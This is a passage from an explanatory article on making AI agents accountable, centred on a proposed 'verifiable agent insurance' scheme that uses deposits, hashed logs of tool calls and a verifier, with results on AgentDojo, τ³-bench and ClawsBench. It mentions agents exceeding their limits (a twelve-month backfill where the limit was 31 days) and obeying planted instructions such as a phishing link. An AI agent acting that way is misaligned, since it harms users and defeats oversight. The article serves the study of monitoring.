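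An approved list also blocks useful requests that nobody thought of. The assistant can pass those to an engineer, who adds the common ones to the list each month. This takes time that the company hoped to save, but if nobody does it, staff will look for a tool without a list.

### Insurance for agents

Hua and colleagues propose a way to pay users when prevention fails. They call it verifiable agent insurance, though it works more like a deposit that an agent's provider forfeits for breaking a promise:

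1. The provider registers a promise and a fixed payout, and deposits money. A program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can quietly edit, holds the deposit.
2. While the agent works, the host records its tool calls and approvals. It sends the user a signed hash after each entry and regularly stores hashes on the blockchain.
3. A user who notices a broken promise files a claim and puts up some money, which they lose if the claim fails.
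4. The provider has three days to hand over the records. An independent verifier compares them with the hashes and checks the promise.
5. If the provider broke the promise, the user gets the payout. The user also wins if the records are missing or altered.

The check is a function φ(T; θ), where T is the record of the session and θ holds the settings. For the sales refresh, θ could specify the tool `run_backfill`, its two dates and a maximum of 31 days. The twelve-month command would exceed that limit, and the verifier could detect this from the two dates alone.

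The rule about missing records may be the best part of the design. Normally the user has to get evidence from the company they are claiming against, but under this rule the provider loses if it can't produce that evidence.

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on recorded runs from three benchmarks. They also changed the software in two of the benchmarks to record permissions and other relevant details in a structured form. The table combines the results of all models tested on each benchmark.

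| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected, with ordinary → fuller records | False alarms, with ordinary → fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 427 | 93%, fuller records not tested | 16 of 194 runs |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 18% → 60% | 1 → 1 of 53 runs |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 38% → 38% | 3 → 5 of 51 runs |
| All three | 709 | 63.6% → 79.8% | 6.7% → 7.4% |

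The overall detection rates depend heavily on AgentDojo, where the researchers, unlike a company, could write promises against known attacks, such as one forbidding a specific phishing link. The customer service result is a better guide to ordinary mistakes, and in that test fuller records more than tripled the detection rate. The office test had too few violations to show much. Language models labelled the runs in both the customer service and office tests, and they agreed with human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled customer service runs and 24 of 30 office runs.

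False alarms would be a problem if a provider checked every session. If 100 of 10,000 sessions broke a promise, then at the overall rates with fuller records, the checks would find about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 730 others. Users file claims only when they suspect something, so a larger share of claims would probably be valid. In one false alarm, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed her address in the request, but the address wasn't on the structured list of permitted recipients.

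Running the system costs less than a cent per session and takes under 80 milliseconds per tool call. But the payout is fixed in advance, so it may cover only a fraction of a $14,400 bill, and the researchers haven't worked out how large payouts and deposits should be. A dishonest provider could also break its promise in sessions it controls and reclaim the deposit before real users file their claims.

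The system can't check vague promises such as "acts sensibly". It also depends on the provider to install the recording software correctly and on the user to notice violations. The sales manager probably wouldn't notice one, so the company would need to have someone else check the records and file claims. If the company built the assistant itself, it would only be paying itself from its own deposit.
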